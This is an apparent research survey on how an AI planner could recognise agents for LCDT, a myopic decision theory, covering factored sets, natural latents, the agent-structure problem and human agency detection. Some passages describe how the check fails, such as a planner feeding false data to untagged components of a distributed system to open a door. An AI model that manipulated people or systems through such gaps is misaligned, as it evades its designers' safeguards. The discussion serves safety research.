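The worked example has the same gap. The frequencies would be identical if the robot pressed a button instead of asking, and an unreliable motor turned the handle. The method would correctly put the button press before the motor's response, but the result wouldn't show whether a person or a motor had turned the handle.

Garrabrant notes this limit when comparing factored sets with Cartesian frames, his earlier framework for describing agents. A Cartesian frame is like a table with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each state of the environment, and the resulting world in each cell. A factored set with two factors contains the same information, except that it "forgets which factor is the agent".

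Once someone has named the agent, the framework can say quite a lot about it. Garrabrant gives a definition of what it means for an agent to observe an event. Suppose a person has a plan for what to do if the robot asks for help. The plan observes the request if it meets two conditions:

- The plan is orthogonal to whether the robot asks.
- If the robot doesn't ask, the plan is orthogonal to everything the person cares about.

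A robot violates the first condition if it predicts people's plans and asks only those who would agree, and the second if it never asks but rewards people it predicts would have agreed. These conditions could help a planner work out what a known agent can respond to, but they also apply to a motor's setting for what to do when someone presses the button.

"Before" is also a weaker relation than "influences". In the comments on *Finite Factored Sets*, the user cousin_it gave an example with numbers in envelopes. Alice might look in three envelopes while Bob separately looks in ten, including those three. Alice might instead look in three and tell Bob the numbers, and Bob then looks in seven more. Or Bob might look in ten and tell Alice about three of them. In all three cases, what Alice knows is strictly before what Bob knows, although in the last one the information travels from Bob to Alice.

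Garrabrant partly agreed, and said this was part of the reason he called the relation time instead of causality. He was comparing the content of what Alice and Bob know, not the physical events in which they learned it. His position is consistent, but applying LCDT requires knowing whether the planner's action can change a person's decision, and a planner that used this order alone could infer influence where there is none.

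Interventions are also harder to define. In a causal graph, setting Y to 1 leaves X unchanged. In a factored set, Garrabrant proposes intervening by changing the values of some factors and keeping the rest. Suppose the factors are X and Z, the robot didn't ask, and the person didn't turn the handle. A planner can imagine Y equal to 1 by changing X, so that the robot asks, or by changing Z, so that the person turns the handle unprompted. Garrabrant thinks this ambiguity explains why some hypothetical questions are unclear, but a version of LCDT would need a rule for choosing which factor to change.

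### Size and later work

The theory covers only finite sets of worlds, but a robot has to deal with continuous positions and times. Garrabrant conjectures that the fundamental theorem also holds for infinite sets of worlds with finitely many factors. He doesn't expect it to hold with infinitely many factors, where even the history of a variable may not be well defined.

Finite problems can also be too large. A set of four worlds has four factorizations, a set of eight has 1,681, and a set of 16 has about 182 billion. Twelve yes-or-no sensor readings allow 4,096 worlds, which give 2⁴⁰⁹⁵ − 1 yes-or-no questions (counting a question and its opposite as one). Garrabrant didn't know whether a computer can always determine if an order follows from a given set of orthogonality facts. The difficulty is that a factored set may include any number of hidden details, and he had no upper limit on how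 many a search would have to consider.

He also suggests that an observer might infer order without any independence. If there are *n* yes-or-no factors and the observer can distinguish more than *n* + 1 worlds, then some combinations of probabilities are impossible, and the pattern in the remaining ones may carry information. This wouldn't help when the person turns the handle on 90% of the days with a request and 20% of the others. Describing that behaviour takes three factors: whether the robot asks, what the person would do if asked, and what they would do otherwise. With only four observable worlds, these factors can produce any combination of probabilities.

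Garrabrant and colleagues use the same construction to turn any causal graph into a factored space model, their 2024 reformulation of finite factored sets. Each variable gets a separate factor for every combination of values of its direct causes. The model preserves the graph's order and independences, and can include variables that are not in the graph.

The conversion is again not enough to represent an agent, because it gives the person's responses and the door's responses separate, independent factors. If someone changed the handle so that turning it locked the door, the person would respond differently, as in the experiments with mechanised graphs. To represent this, a modeller would have to add a variable for how the handle works and include its factor in the history of the person's policy. A factored set can express that dependence, but the modeller has to know that it exists and that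 it is a sign of an agent.

*Factored Space Models* mentions agents only briefly, when discussing future uses. Garrabrant and colleagues think a theory of causality that covers several levels of description may help in understanding agents through the intentional stance, or as systems whose actions result from their models of the consequences. They don't develop the idea. No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used the framework to find agents in a world model. The posts on LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* page include introductions, toy examples and a reformulation of the theory, but apparently no attempt to build an agent detector.

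## Whether agency is a natural abstraction

Nearly every method described so far needs a definition or an example of an agent before the search begins. Supplying one might be unnecessary if any capable learner forms the concept of an agent without help. A robot's world model would then already distinguish the person from the door, and its designers would only have to find where the model represents that distinction.

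John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, has proposed a general hypothesis of this kind. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he divides the natural abstraction hypothesis into three parts:

- The physical world has a broad class of abstractions that many different kinds of minds will converge on.
- People mostly use these same abstractions.
- The abstractions mostly consist of information that is relevant at a distance.

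For example, a water bottle contains an enormous number of atoms, but someone across the room needs to know little more than the six numbers that describe its position and orientation. Wentworth has proved the telephone theorem for worlds in which things directly affect only their neighbours. In such worlds, the only information that still matters over a long distance is information that passes almost perfectly from each place to the next, because noise destroys the rest.

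Wentworth considers an agent to be an abstraction, and the boundary between an agent and its surroundings to be the boundary of that abstraction. He thinks agency is a clean concept that nobody has yet found the right language for. But he groups it with mathematical abstractions such as information, not with physical ones such as bottles, and he concedes that his framework can't yet handle the mathematical ones. So even if the framework explains why different learners would have the concept of a bottle, it may not explain why they would have the concept of an agent.

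### Natural latents

A latent is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observations. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives two conditions for a latent to be natural. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system, and Λ the latent.

- Mediation: given Λ, neither part provides any information about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part is enough to recover Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε. Here H is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing one part, and ε is a small allowance for error.

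Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. If the first batch contains 700 heads, we should expect about 700 in the second. But if we already know the coin's bias, we learn nothing more about the second batch from the first. We can also estimate the bias from either batch, usually to within about three percentage points. Because the bias meets both of these conditions, at least approximately, it is approximately a natural latent. Other summaries of the flips meet only one of them.

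| Candidate latent | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | yes | approximately |
| Which side came up more often in the first batch | no, because 900 heads in one batch still suggests about 900 in the other | approximately, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty left after seeing only the second batch |
| The exact sequence of the first batch | yes | no, because the second batch doesn't reveal it |

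Natural latents guarantee that one learner's concept can be translated into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that meets the mediation condition. If Alice's latent is also redundant, then Bob's latent determines it:

1. All the information that X₁ and X₂ share passes through Bob's latent, because his latent meets the mediation condition.
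2. Alice's latent is part of that shared information, because she can recover it from either part.
3. Anyone who knows Bob's latent can therefore work out Alice's.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice's latent must then be recoverable from X₁ alone and, by the same argument, from X₂ alone. Both results still hold if the conditions are only approximately met.

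If agency is a natural abstraction, that would help with missed agents. Suppose a robot models a person as nerves and muscles, and its model fully explains how the person's behaviour on one day relates to their behaviour on another. If "wants the door shut" is a natural latent over the two days, the robot's model contains enough information to work out whether the person wants the door shut. But the model may have no variable that represents this. The information may be spread over thousands of numbers, and somebody still has to find the calculation that extracts it.

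### The parts and the latent for an agent

Wentworth and Lorell don't apply their conditions to an agent, but a simple case shows what this might involve. Suppose a person is equally likely to prefer a door open or shut, and leaves it the preferred way on 90% of visits. The two parts are the person's visits in two different weeks, which are independent given the preference. One visit leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the preference, but nine visits leave only about 0.005, so the preference is very nearly a natural latent if each week has nine visits.

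The conditions for a natural latent pick out stable facts about a thing, whether or not it chooses anything. A mechanical door closer with an unreliable two-position setting would give the same numbers. The coin's bias is also approximately a natural latent, though a coin is not an agent.

Goals can also fail the mediation condition when the parts are close together. Someone who wants a warm room can shut the door or turn on the heater, and once one of these has worked, they have less reason to do the other. So even an observer who knows the goal can learn something about one action from the other. Adding the room's temperature to the latent might fix this, but then a shut door may not be enough to recover the latent. Behaviour looks like an agent's partly because it can reach the same end in several ways, so this problem is probably common.

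For the general concept of an agent, the parts would have to be different agents, such as a person, a dog and a company. The latent would be something we could learn from any one of them that accounted for everything they had in common. One candidate is that they change their behaviour when its results change. However, people and dogs both get hungry, and people and companies both use language, so this candidate alone doesn't meet the mediation condition.

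Wentworth and Lorell stress that a natural latent doesn't always exist. An exact one exists only if each part determines the same shared value and the parts are independent given that value. No result from 2025 or 2026 seems to show that agents have such a value in common, even approximately.

### Bacteria, markets and a thousand games

Wentworth's interest in agency began with the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards sugar. Molecules on its surface gain phosphate groups when they detect sugar and lose them at a steady rate. If the sugar level stays constant, the number of phosphate groups returns to normal, so a high number indicates that the sugar is increasing. The bacterium keeps swimming while the number is high. If the sugar is decreasing, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction.

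Biologists' formal models of *E. coli* contain only chemistry and feedback, but Wentworth says most biologists think of the bacterium as gathering information and making decisions. The full models are too large to understand directly, and describing the bacterium as an agent gives good intuitions about them. This is evidence that the concept of agency is useful for more than predicting people. It is weaker evidence that different kinds of minds converge on the concept, because the biologists are all human.

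His other example is financial markets, which may have no utility function even when they are ideal. This is surprising because it's very hard to make money reliably at an efficient market's expense, and certain theorems seem to imply that anything nobody can exploit like this maximises expected utility. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares, and later hold 150 of each. The market might then trade them one for one or two for one, depending on which trades happened in between, because some trades leave more wealth with people who like Apple and others with people who like Google. Wentworth concludes that the theory of ideal agents needs correcting. An agent detector that looks for a single utility function could miss a market, even if it's useful to describe the market in terms of goals.

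The general argument for convergence is that modelling goals saves effort. *A gears level model of agency* treats people and animals as whole objects with their own rules, because nobody can predict a person by modelling every particle. A learner with limited memory therefore has a reason to describe people at a higher level.

*Agency As a Natural Abstraction* (Thane Ruthenis, 2022) makes a related argument that any sufficiently powerful AI will be an optimiser. It considers 1,000 systems, each trained on a different game, with a manager that chooses which one to use. A single system could play all 1,000 games by storing the same collection of tricks, but this would take a lot of memory. The specialists all win under their own rules, so the efficient way to summarise them is a system that works out how to win under whatever rules it faces, which is an optimiser. The same reasoning applies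 to the real world, which resembles a large collection of games because chemistry, psychology and politics all behave differently.

Commenters questioned whether such a system would have goals in the real world, and whether anything could be both fully general and efficient. A system may also become an agent without being able to recognise one. Ruthenis says the learner's general model of how to handle new rules must include the idea of pursuing a goal. But a system can search for good moves without representing search as something that others do, just as a calculator can multiply without a concept of multiplication.

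The evidence that Ruthenis cites also suggests that systems may converge on an abstraction only when what it describes varies in their training. Researchers examined a system trained on the video game CoinRun and found understandable features in only one layer. These features located objects such as enemies and coins, whose positions varied between levels. The rules of the game never changed, and the researchers found no understandable representation of them. By analogy, a robot that has met only people who open doors on request may have no reason to learn that people have goals.

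One commenter wondered whether very capable systems might go back to detailed representations that people can't understand. Ruthenis replied that a system might use such representations for a particular task but would keep the higher-level concepts, because modelling individual atoms takes far more computation and barely improves predictions. If this is right, greater capability wouldn't by itself make a planner stop representing people as people.

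### Whether behaviour implies structure

If everything that behaves like an agent also works like one inside, learners would have a real category to discover. *Agent structure problem* defines the problem as a "pre-formal conjecture" that agent-like behaviour probably implies agent-like structure. Garrabrant posed a version of it in 2019. The answer matters for tags because a system's internal structure could help predict its behaviour in situations where nobody has observed it.

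*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) discusses a version of the problem for which Thomas Kwa had offered a $5,000 prize. The aim is to prove that if a system reliably steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process. A search process here is a part that interacts with the rest of the system only by taking in a goal and returning a plan. Proving that the system behaves as if it had these parts would not count.

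The standard test case is a giant lookup table, which lists an action for every possible series of observations. It can behave exactly like an agent without modelling or planning anything. If a robot makes one of four observations at each step, a table covering 10 steps needs about 1.4 million rows, and one covering 20 needs about 1.5 trillion.

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, proposes ruling out lookup tables by their length. He would run every possible policy in many environments and keep only those that perform well and have short descriptions. The length limit can't be too strict, because a ten-line program can't do much. He wants to find a function that gives the minimum agent structure a policy could have, based on its length, running time and shortfall from ideal performance. Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, supports using length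 to exclude tables. Even with the most efficient encoding, a table grows as entries are added, so a program that calculates the answers is eventually shorter than the table.

A policy that isn't a table may still not be an agent. Altair gives the example of a policy that solves every maze without loops by always following the left-hand wall. He suggests that the environments must be varied enough for such tricks to fail. He says he doesn't yet have a conjecture, because most of the objects it would involve still need definitions.

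Alex Flint offered several possible counterexamples in a comment on Wentworth's post. A virus can make a whole population cough, and a computer program can wait 24 hours and then take over other computers, though neither plans anything. Another commenter replied that these systems aren't reliable, since people can develop immunity or fix the security flaw. Evolution is harder to dismiss because it adapts to obstacles, and it has a world model and a search process only if we stretch both terms.

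Flint also described an agent whose world model nobody could find, because it never stores its overall view of the world. It repeatedly samples many possible world models, scores each against the evidence, and adjusts its plan slightly in the direction that each model recommends, giving more weight to models with better scores. He argued that it should end up with the same plan as an agent that models first and plans afterwards, although it would need more computation. So the conjecture probably has to be limited to efficient systems. A planner deciding whether to tag this system as an agent would learn more from its behaviour than from a search for separate parts.

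### Natural kinds

Philosophers use the term "natural kind" for a category that reflects how the world is, not just the interests of the people using it. Some critics deny that agency is a natural kind. A person's behaviour comes from a tangle of impulses, habits and emotions, and on this view "agent" is a convenient summary of that tangle. The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly argued that personal identity has no clear boundary and consists entirely of other facts. The summary works well when people use it to describe each other, but it may mislead us about AI systems, whose behaviour arises differently.

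The critics also worry that treating agency as a natural kind makes utility maximisation look like the form that every real agent is approaching. One argument for seeing it that way is that agents that don't maximise utility would accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. But suppose someone would rather be a good writer than a bad one, would rather be a good lawyer than a bad one, and has no preference between the two careers. They can avoid the losing trades by giving up a career only for a strictly better one. Like Wentworth's market, they can't be exploited even though they have no single ranking of outcomes.

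Defenders reply that this objection applies to only one theory of agents. They can also use a weaker standard, associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, on which a concept is a natural kind if it is useful in our best science. Agency meets that standard about as well as many biological concepts do, and a standard strict enough to exclude agency might exclude them too. The critics concede that agency is a useful concept and that "natural kind" may lack a sharp boundary. The two sides still disagree mostly about whether a concept that works for people and animals will also work for new kinds of AI system. The weaker standard doesn't settle this, because a concept can be useful in biology and misleading elsewhere.

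A category can have fuzzy edges without being arbitrary. When asked about whales, Wentworth replied that words refer to clusters of similar things, and that a whale belongs with the mammals but also lies at the edge of the fish cluster. Grouping whales with fish is more informative for someone studying body shape, but less so for someone studying metabolism or genes, who learns more by grouping them with mammals. This defends the word "fish" well, but a planner has to decide whether to tag each thing as an agent, and the best answer for an edge case may depend on what the tags are for.

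### Four choices of frame

Another challenge is Abel and colleagues' argument, described earlier, that agency depends on a choice of reference frame. The table shows the choice behind each of their four conditions.

| Property | What the observer has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Having a boundary | what counts as inside | a learning program may include its random number generator and its whole neural network, or only the network's last few layers |
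| Being the source of its actions | which causal variables to use | a wall "falls over", but the energy came from a wrecking ball |
| Having a goal | what makes a goal meaningful | a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock |
| Adapting | which changes in behaviour count | a fixed policy varies its action with its input, but always gives the same action for the same input |

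Different learners could converge on the same concept of agency even if it depends on a frame of reference. Speed also depends on a frame, but two physicists will agree about it if they use the same frame, and can convert their measurements if they don't. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem similarly applies only if both learners make the same predictions about the same two parts of the world. If the system itself doesn't determine such choices, the natural abstraction hypothesis holds for agency only if capable learners make similar ones anyway, perhaps because some frames predict much better than others. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible way to choose frames, but leave the comparison with other principles to later research.

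### Agents in pieces

AI systems may not divide into units that fit the human concept of an agent. *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* questions the assumption that future AI agents will be practically indivisible, like a single model. Designers could instead build components that each have some important aspect of agency without being agents themselves. Large organisations already divide agency in this way.

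Suppose one model predicts deliveries to a warehouse, another proposes times to open its door, a manager sets the goal each morning, and an ordinary program works the lock. A planner that wants the door open could send false delivery data to the first model. If only the manager is tagged as an agent, LCDT doesn't stop this plan. If the whole arrangement is tagged as an agent, LCDT stops the plan, but the planner also can't plan to open the lock.

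A concept of agent learned from people and animals gives little guidance about distributed systems, because a person's predictions, plans and goals normally come in one body. One open question in *Selection Theorems*, an outline of Wentworth's research programme, is how an abstract agent relates to the physical material it is made from, which becomes a practical question when the system is distributed.

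### Some concept, the same boundaries, and the right concept

The claim that agency is a natural abstraction combines three claims that could be true or false separately. The most plausible is that capable learners converge on some concept of agent, at least if their training includes varied agents. Knowing people's goals makes them much easier to predict, so training a learner to predict people strongly favors representing their goals. Researchers can check for this convergence by looking inside trained networks.

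Learners are much less likely to agree about boundary cases. People who have thought carefully about agency disagree about whether thermostats, markets, evolution and trained networks are agents. Two learners could agree about every person and dog they meet and still disagree about a language model, if they rely on different features that people and dogs share. Designers who checked a robot's tags only on people and animals wouldn't discover such a disagreement.

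The remaining claim, that the shared concept is the one safety requires, may be false. Learners would converge on a concept because it helps with prediction, and the category that best helps with prediction may be too broad or too narrow for a particular safety method. If the category included insects, a robot using LCDT couldn't plan to lure wasps out of a kitchen with sugar, and if it included markets, the robot couldn't plan to influence a price. A concept based on the ability to steer distant parts of the world might exclude newborn babies, who have little of that ability. A robot that must not manipulate people's preferences would then have no tag on babies, whose preferences are the easiest to shape.

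## How people over-attribute agency

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* suggests that a system could get cautious tags by copying human judgement. This relies on people seeing too many agents, but people who do so can still miss real ones. Suppose a person looks at 100 things, 20 of which are agents, and calls 30 of the 100 agents. If only 12 of those 30 are agents, the person has over-attributed agency 18 times and still missed 8 agents. A planner that copied these tags would be free to manipulate those 8.

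### Two triangles, a disc and a door

The best-known evidence that people see agents easily comes from a film of about two and a half minutes. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a section that opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel made the film by moving cardboard shapes slightly between exposures, and showed it to three groups of undergraduate women (*An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, 1944).

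The 34 women in the first group were asked only to write down what happened. Of these, 33 described the actions of living things, mostly people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. All 33 wrote that the triangles fight, that the large one gets shut in the house and tries to get out, and that the shapes move the door rather than being moved by it. The remaining woman wrote about rectangles and circular motion, but even she eventually called the large triangle "he".

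The 36 women in the second group were told to interpret the shapes as people. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive or something similar, and 33 said the disc went into the house for protection or out of fear. Half thought the triangles were two men fighting over a woman. The third group, of 44, saw the film backwards. All but two again described human actions, but their stories, including what the characters wanted, varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner whom the disc had come to kill. In another, the triangles were parents arguing over a child.

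*The Representation of Agents in Auditory Verbal Hallucinations* cites Heider and Simmel's film as evidence that people are strongly biased towards seeing agency when what they perceive is ambiguous, but this reads too much into the film. Heider and Simmel planned the shapes' movements as a fight, a chase and an escape, and they didn't show anyone a film of aimless movement for comparison. They also used a few human terms in their own description because a purely geometrical one would have been too complicated. A viewer who wrote that the triangle wanted to get out may have been summarising its movements in the same way, without believing that it wanted anything.

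### Infants and the unnecessary jump

Adults might see people in moving shapes because they have spent years watching people. To find out how early this starts, researchers measure how long infants look at a scene, assuming that infants look longer at something unexpected.

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues tested whether infants expect a moving shape to pursue its goal efficiently. Infants repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The researchers then removed the rectangle. In one version the small circle still jumped, and in the other it went straight to the large circle. Twelve-month-olds looked longer at the jump, which was familiar but no longer served any purpose. Infants who had only memorised the movement should have found the straight path more surprising.

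*Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reports the same result for nine-month-olds, though six-month-olds did not show it. In a control experiment, the rectangle stood behind the small circle from the start, so the jump was never necessary. Infants who had watched this version did not look longer at the jump in the test. Csibra also describes an experiment in which a large ball chased a small one and had to go around a gap that was too narrow for it. When the researchers widened the gap, twelve-month-olds looked longer if the large ball still took the detour, although they had never seen it catch the small one.

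*Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025) includes a similar test. After a helper removed an obstacle, a character either went straight to an object or took an unnecessary detour. The 24 twelve-month-olds looked longer at the detour. The Bayes factor was about 324, so the data were about 324 times more probable if infants find the detour surprising than if they don't. But another experiment in the paper found no support for the idea that infants understand helping as making someone else better off, so infants may recognise a goal without understanding much else about the agent.

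Some other results from infant research have not replicated. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) tested whether 160 two-year-olds would look in advance at the place where someone was about to act. Only about half did, even though two of the original researchers took part in the replication. This experiment measured something different from the jumping-circle experiment, so it doesn't overturn that result, but it is a reason for caution in interpreting where infants look. On Csibra's account, infants only connect the circle's movement, its surroundings and its end state, and expect the movement to be efficient. He doesn't claim that they ascribe beliefs or desires to the circle.

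### What makes something look like an agent

*The role of behavioral cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy* (Biro, Csibra and Gergely, 2007) sorts the cues that researchers have proposed into three types.

| Type of cue | Examples | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Human features | eyes, a face, hands, bodily movements | a human |
| Self-propulsion | starting to move without a push, abrupt changes of speed or direction | an agent |
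| Adjustment to circumstances | reaching the same end by different routes, avoiding unnecessary detours | a goal-directed action |

Researchers disagree about whether infants need to recognise a human or a self-moving thing before they see a goal. *Goal attribution without agency cues* (1999) argues that they don't, and that infants initially see a goal in the behaviour of anything that acts efficiently.

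Other experiments suggest that infants are sometimes reluctant to see goals. In studies by Amanda Woodward that Biro and colleagues describe, a hand repeatedly grasped one of two toys. After Woodward swapped the toys, six- and nine-month-olds expected the hand to reach for the same toy in its new place. They showed no such expectation when a rod, a mechanical claw, or even a gloved hand did the reaching. Later researchers got infants to see a goal in the movements of rods and boxes by adding cues, such as self-propulsion or a visible effect on the toy.

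Another cue to agency is responding in turn, which an object can do without a face or movement towards a goal. Beier and Carey (2013) describe earlier work in which infants from four months old preferred things that responded to them often but not every time. Infants also seem to treat an unfamiliar object as an agent after watching it take turns with an experimenter.

### Seeing one dot chase another

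In *The Psychophysics of Chasing*, Gao, Newman and Scholl (2009) asked people to find a chase among moving discs. One disc, the "wolf", pursued another, the "sheep", while the other discs moved at random. Because the task had a right answer, it could measure how accurately people detect agents, which descriptions of a film can't do.

Gao and colleagues showed people moving shapes, one of which (the "wolf") chased another (the "sheep"), and varied how directly the wolf pursued the sheep. People found the chase easily when the wolf headed more or less straight for the sheep, and did worse as its course became less direct. When the shapes had a visible front, the direction they faced also mattered. If the wolf strayed far enough from a direct course, people couldn't readily see that it was chasing anything, although it was still closing in. Gao and colleagues called this stalking. A stalking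 wolf can still be quite efficient. If its heading varies evenly up to 60 degrees on either side of the direct line, its progress towards a distant sheep is about 83% of the distance it travels.

Even an obvious chase takes effort to find. *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* reports that each additional object on the screen slowed the search for a chase about twice as much as it slowed the search for objects of the same colour. To find the chase, people had to check the objects in small groups.

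People also seem to expect an agent to be a separate object. In *The 'Units' of Perceived Animacy* (van Buren, Gao and Scholl, 2016), people were worse at detecting the chase when the wolf and sheep were connected to other discs than when they moved independently. This expectation is a problem for a system that has to find agents inside larger structures, such as one program among many in a data centre.

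### The argument from unequal costs

According to the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie, people evolved to see too many agents because mistaking a predator for a rustling tree was more dangerous than the opposite mistake. The psychologist Justin Barrett called the supposed mechanism a hyperactive agency detection device. *Religion and Morality* distinguishes a narrow version of the idea, in which people perceive agents in ambiguous shapes and sounds, from a broader one, in which they also attribute unexplained events to agents. Researchers developed the idea mainly to explain belief in gods and spirits.

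The argument applies error management theory, which holds that natural selection favours making the less harmful mistake more often. *The Agential View of Misfortune* compares this to a test for lung cancer, where missing a tumour is generally worse than reporting one that isn't there. An animal that is too cautious might miss a meal, while one that isn't cautious enough might die.

Suppose missing an agent costs 100, a false alarm costs 1, and a correct answer costs nothing. Let *p* be the probability that an agent is present. Answering "no agent" has an expected cost of 100*p*, and answering "agent" has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Answering "agent" is cheaper if

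1 − *p* < 100*p*, which means *p* > 1/101, or about 1%.

If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a missed predator does 100, whether to run from a rustle depends on how likely it is to be a predator. At a 2% chance, predators cause about 20 of every 1,000 rustles, so always running does 980 units of harm and never running does 2,000. At 0.5%, always running does 995 and never running does only 500. Someone who always runs at 2% has 49 false alarms for every real predator, so an observer might easily conclude that the person was imagining predators, even though running is the less harmful policy.

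But this argument is about what to do, and it doesn't require false beliefs. A person can run away while thinking that the noise was probably the wind. An observer would see them treat every rustle as a lion, but they might still give a well-calibrated answer if asked afterwards what made the noise.

Also, a fear of predators would make people notice things that might harm them, but LCDT has to recognise anyone the planner might manipulate. A baby or a distracted visitor poses no threat, so the evolutionary argument gives little reason to expect people to be especially alert to them.

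### Testing the hypothesis

If people have a general bias towards seeing agents, they should report more of them when they can't see well. *I see moving people* (Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol, 2026) tested this with 74 participants. Each display lasted two seconds and showed 12 white dots among 24 to 192 distracting dots. In half the displays, the 12 dots moved like the joints of a person walking. In the other half, they were scattered across the screen. Participants judged 160 displays in total.

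The researchers told one group that each display had a 75% chance of containing a walker, and told the other group 25%. The actual chance was 50% for both groups. The researchers measured each person's general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" separately from their ability to tell the displays apart.

People who expected more walkers answered "yes" more often. The difference was clearest with the most distracting dots, where the groups' response bias differed by 0.53. For someone guessing blindly, a shift of that size would reduce "yes" answers from 50% to about 30%. With the fewest distracting dots, the standardised difference was about half as large.

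Adding more distracting dots made people more likely to answer "no" overall, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a fixed bias towards seeing agents. A detector with a threshold of 1 in 101 should nearly always answer "yes" when it has no visual evidence and starts from a 25% or 75% chance of a walker. But participants faced no predator, and missing a walker was no worse for them than a false alarm. The result counts against a bias that operates everywhere, but people might still be more ready to see an agent when missing one is dangerous.

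Szymanek and colleagues favour the predictive-processing account of agency detection, which Marc Andersen proposed as an alternative. On this account, the brain combines what it expects with what it senses, and relies more on expectation when the senses are unreliable. Bayes' rule gives the same pattern. Suppose one person expects a walker with 75% probability and another with 25%. If the display provides no useful evidence, both should keep their estimates. If a clearer display is 50 times as likely without a walker as with one, the estimates should fall to about 6% and 0.7%, and both people should answer "no".

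The experiment doesn't fully establish that expectations changed what people saw, because participants who were unsure could sensibly have used the stated odds to guess. Expectations also had no detectable effect on the answers of the 26 participants who worked out the study's purpose before it was half over.

Attempts to link agent detection to religious or paranormal belief have given mixed results. In an earlier study that Szymanek and colleagues describe, believers in the paranormal reported more walkers that weren't there than sceptics did. In a later one, reminding people of supernatural ideas did not affect their bias. Supernatural belief alone did not predict bias in the 2026 experiment either. But *Chasing the supernatural* (Bai, Weisman and colleagues, 2025) reported a link between spiritual experiences and seeing animacy in moving shapes. Such a link could show that some people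 see more agents than others do, but not that people in general see too many.

Expecting to see something can lead people to see it when it isn't there. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* describes an experiment in which people who had been told that images of pure noise might contain letters or faces reported seeing them more than a third of the time. The same thing could happen to people hired to label agents for a training set. If the instructions imply that most scenes contain an agent, the labelers will probably mark some things that aren't agents, and if the instructions imply that agents are rare, they may miss some.

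### Agents that people overlook

Most of the cues that make things look like agents are visible within a few seconds. A climbing plant that bends towards a support over several days shows none of them at normal speed, though it can look as if it is reaching in sped-up film. Whether the plant is an agent is debatable, but the same problem arises with a slow negotiator or a program that acts once a month, because someone who watched either for a minute would have no reason to suspect a goal.

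Distributed agents are also hard to recognize because they may have no single visible body. People talk easily about what a company wants, but they learn to do this from language, not from watching a shape move. If a dozen programs jointly control the doors of a building, an observer may see only a dozen devices. A system trained on human labels for images and videos would probably leave such agents untagged, and one trained on text would do better only if people had already written about them as agents.

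People also deny agency to other people they can plainly see. Slave-owning societies treated enslaved people as property in law, but also punished them for disobeying and made laws to stop them from escaping, which makes sense only for beings that choose what to do. A system that copied the legal classification would fail to identify millions of people as agents. It would be more likely to identify them if it looked at whom the owners threatened, watched and bargained with, although it would then also be learning from people who manipulated the agents they identified.

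### Chatbots

*The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (2025) suggests that a readiness to detect agents may help explain why people treat language models as human. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) argues that over-detection is probably the main reason AI ethicists take an interest in various AI systems. Both apply the evolutionary hypothesis to a new case, so the mixed evidence for that hypothesis weakens their explanations too. Neither argument shows how often chatbot users over-attribute agency.

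The usual cues also fit chatbots badly. A chatbot in a text window has no body, so it has neither the left-right symmetry nor the seemingly goal-directed movement that the 2026 article mentions. Turn-taking seems to fit better. A chatbot responds to nearly every message, but rarely in exactly the same words, which resembles the frequent but imperfect responses that infants prefer. It also uses human language, which until recently was a reliable sign of a person.

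Whether people are wrong to see an agent in a chatbot depends on what they ascribe to it. The 2026 article uses "agency or mentality" for a range of things, from having goals to having feelings or moral status. For LCDT, the only relevant question is whether the system makes decisions, which doesn't depend on feelings. If designers ask people whether a chatbot "has a mind", someone who doubts that it has feelings may answer "no" and so supply the wrong label. It would be more useful to ask whether the chatbot would adapt if its actions had different effects, which is Kenton and colleagues' criterion, though most people would find that harder to answer.

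### Copying what people say and copying what they do

What people say about a thing's agency doesn't always match how they treat it. Nearly everyone who described the triangle said that it tried to get out of the house, but they didn't have to act on that description. People say that a car doesn't want to start, then check the battery. Others insist that a chatbot is just a program, then explain their problem to it and argue when it disagrees. A system that learns from what people say may therefore tag different things as agents from one that learns from what they do. The table gives plausible guesses, not measurements, of what each might learn.

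| What people encounter | What they tend to say | What they tend to do | Tag learned from words | Tag learned from actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle in a film | it is trying to escape | watch | agent | none |
| Motorised door | it opens automatically | step in front of the sensor | none | none |
| Chatbot | opinions differ | ask, explain, argue | uncertain | agent |
| Company | it wants higher prices | negotiate with its staff | agent | staff only |
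| Newborn baby | it wants to be fed | feed and comfort it | agent | probably agent |
| Group of programs that jointly control doors | the doors are acting up | call a technician | none | none |

A system that copied how people talk would probably mistake more things for agents, especially in stories, animations and machines with faces. Copying how people act would avoid many of these mistakes, but people's actions also depend on what they can gain from treating something as an agent. They have little reason to bargain with a stranger who can't help them, so the system might learn that such strangers aren't agents.

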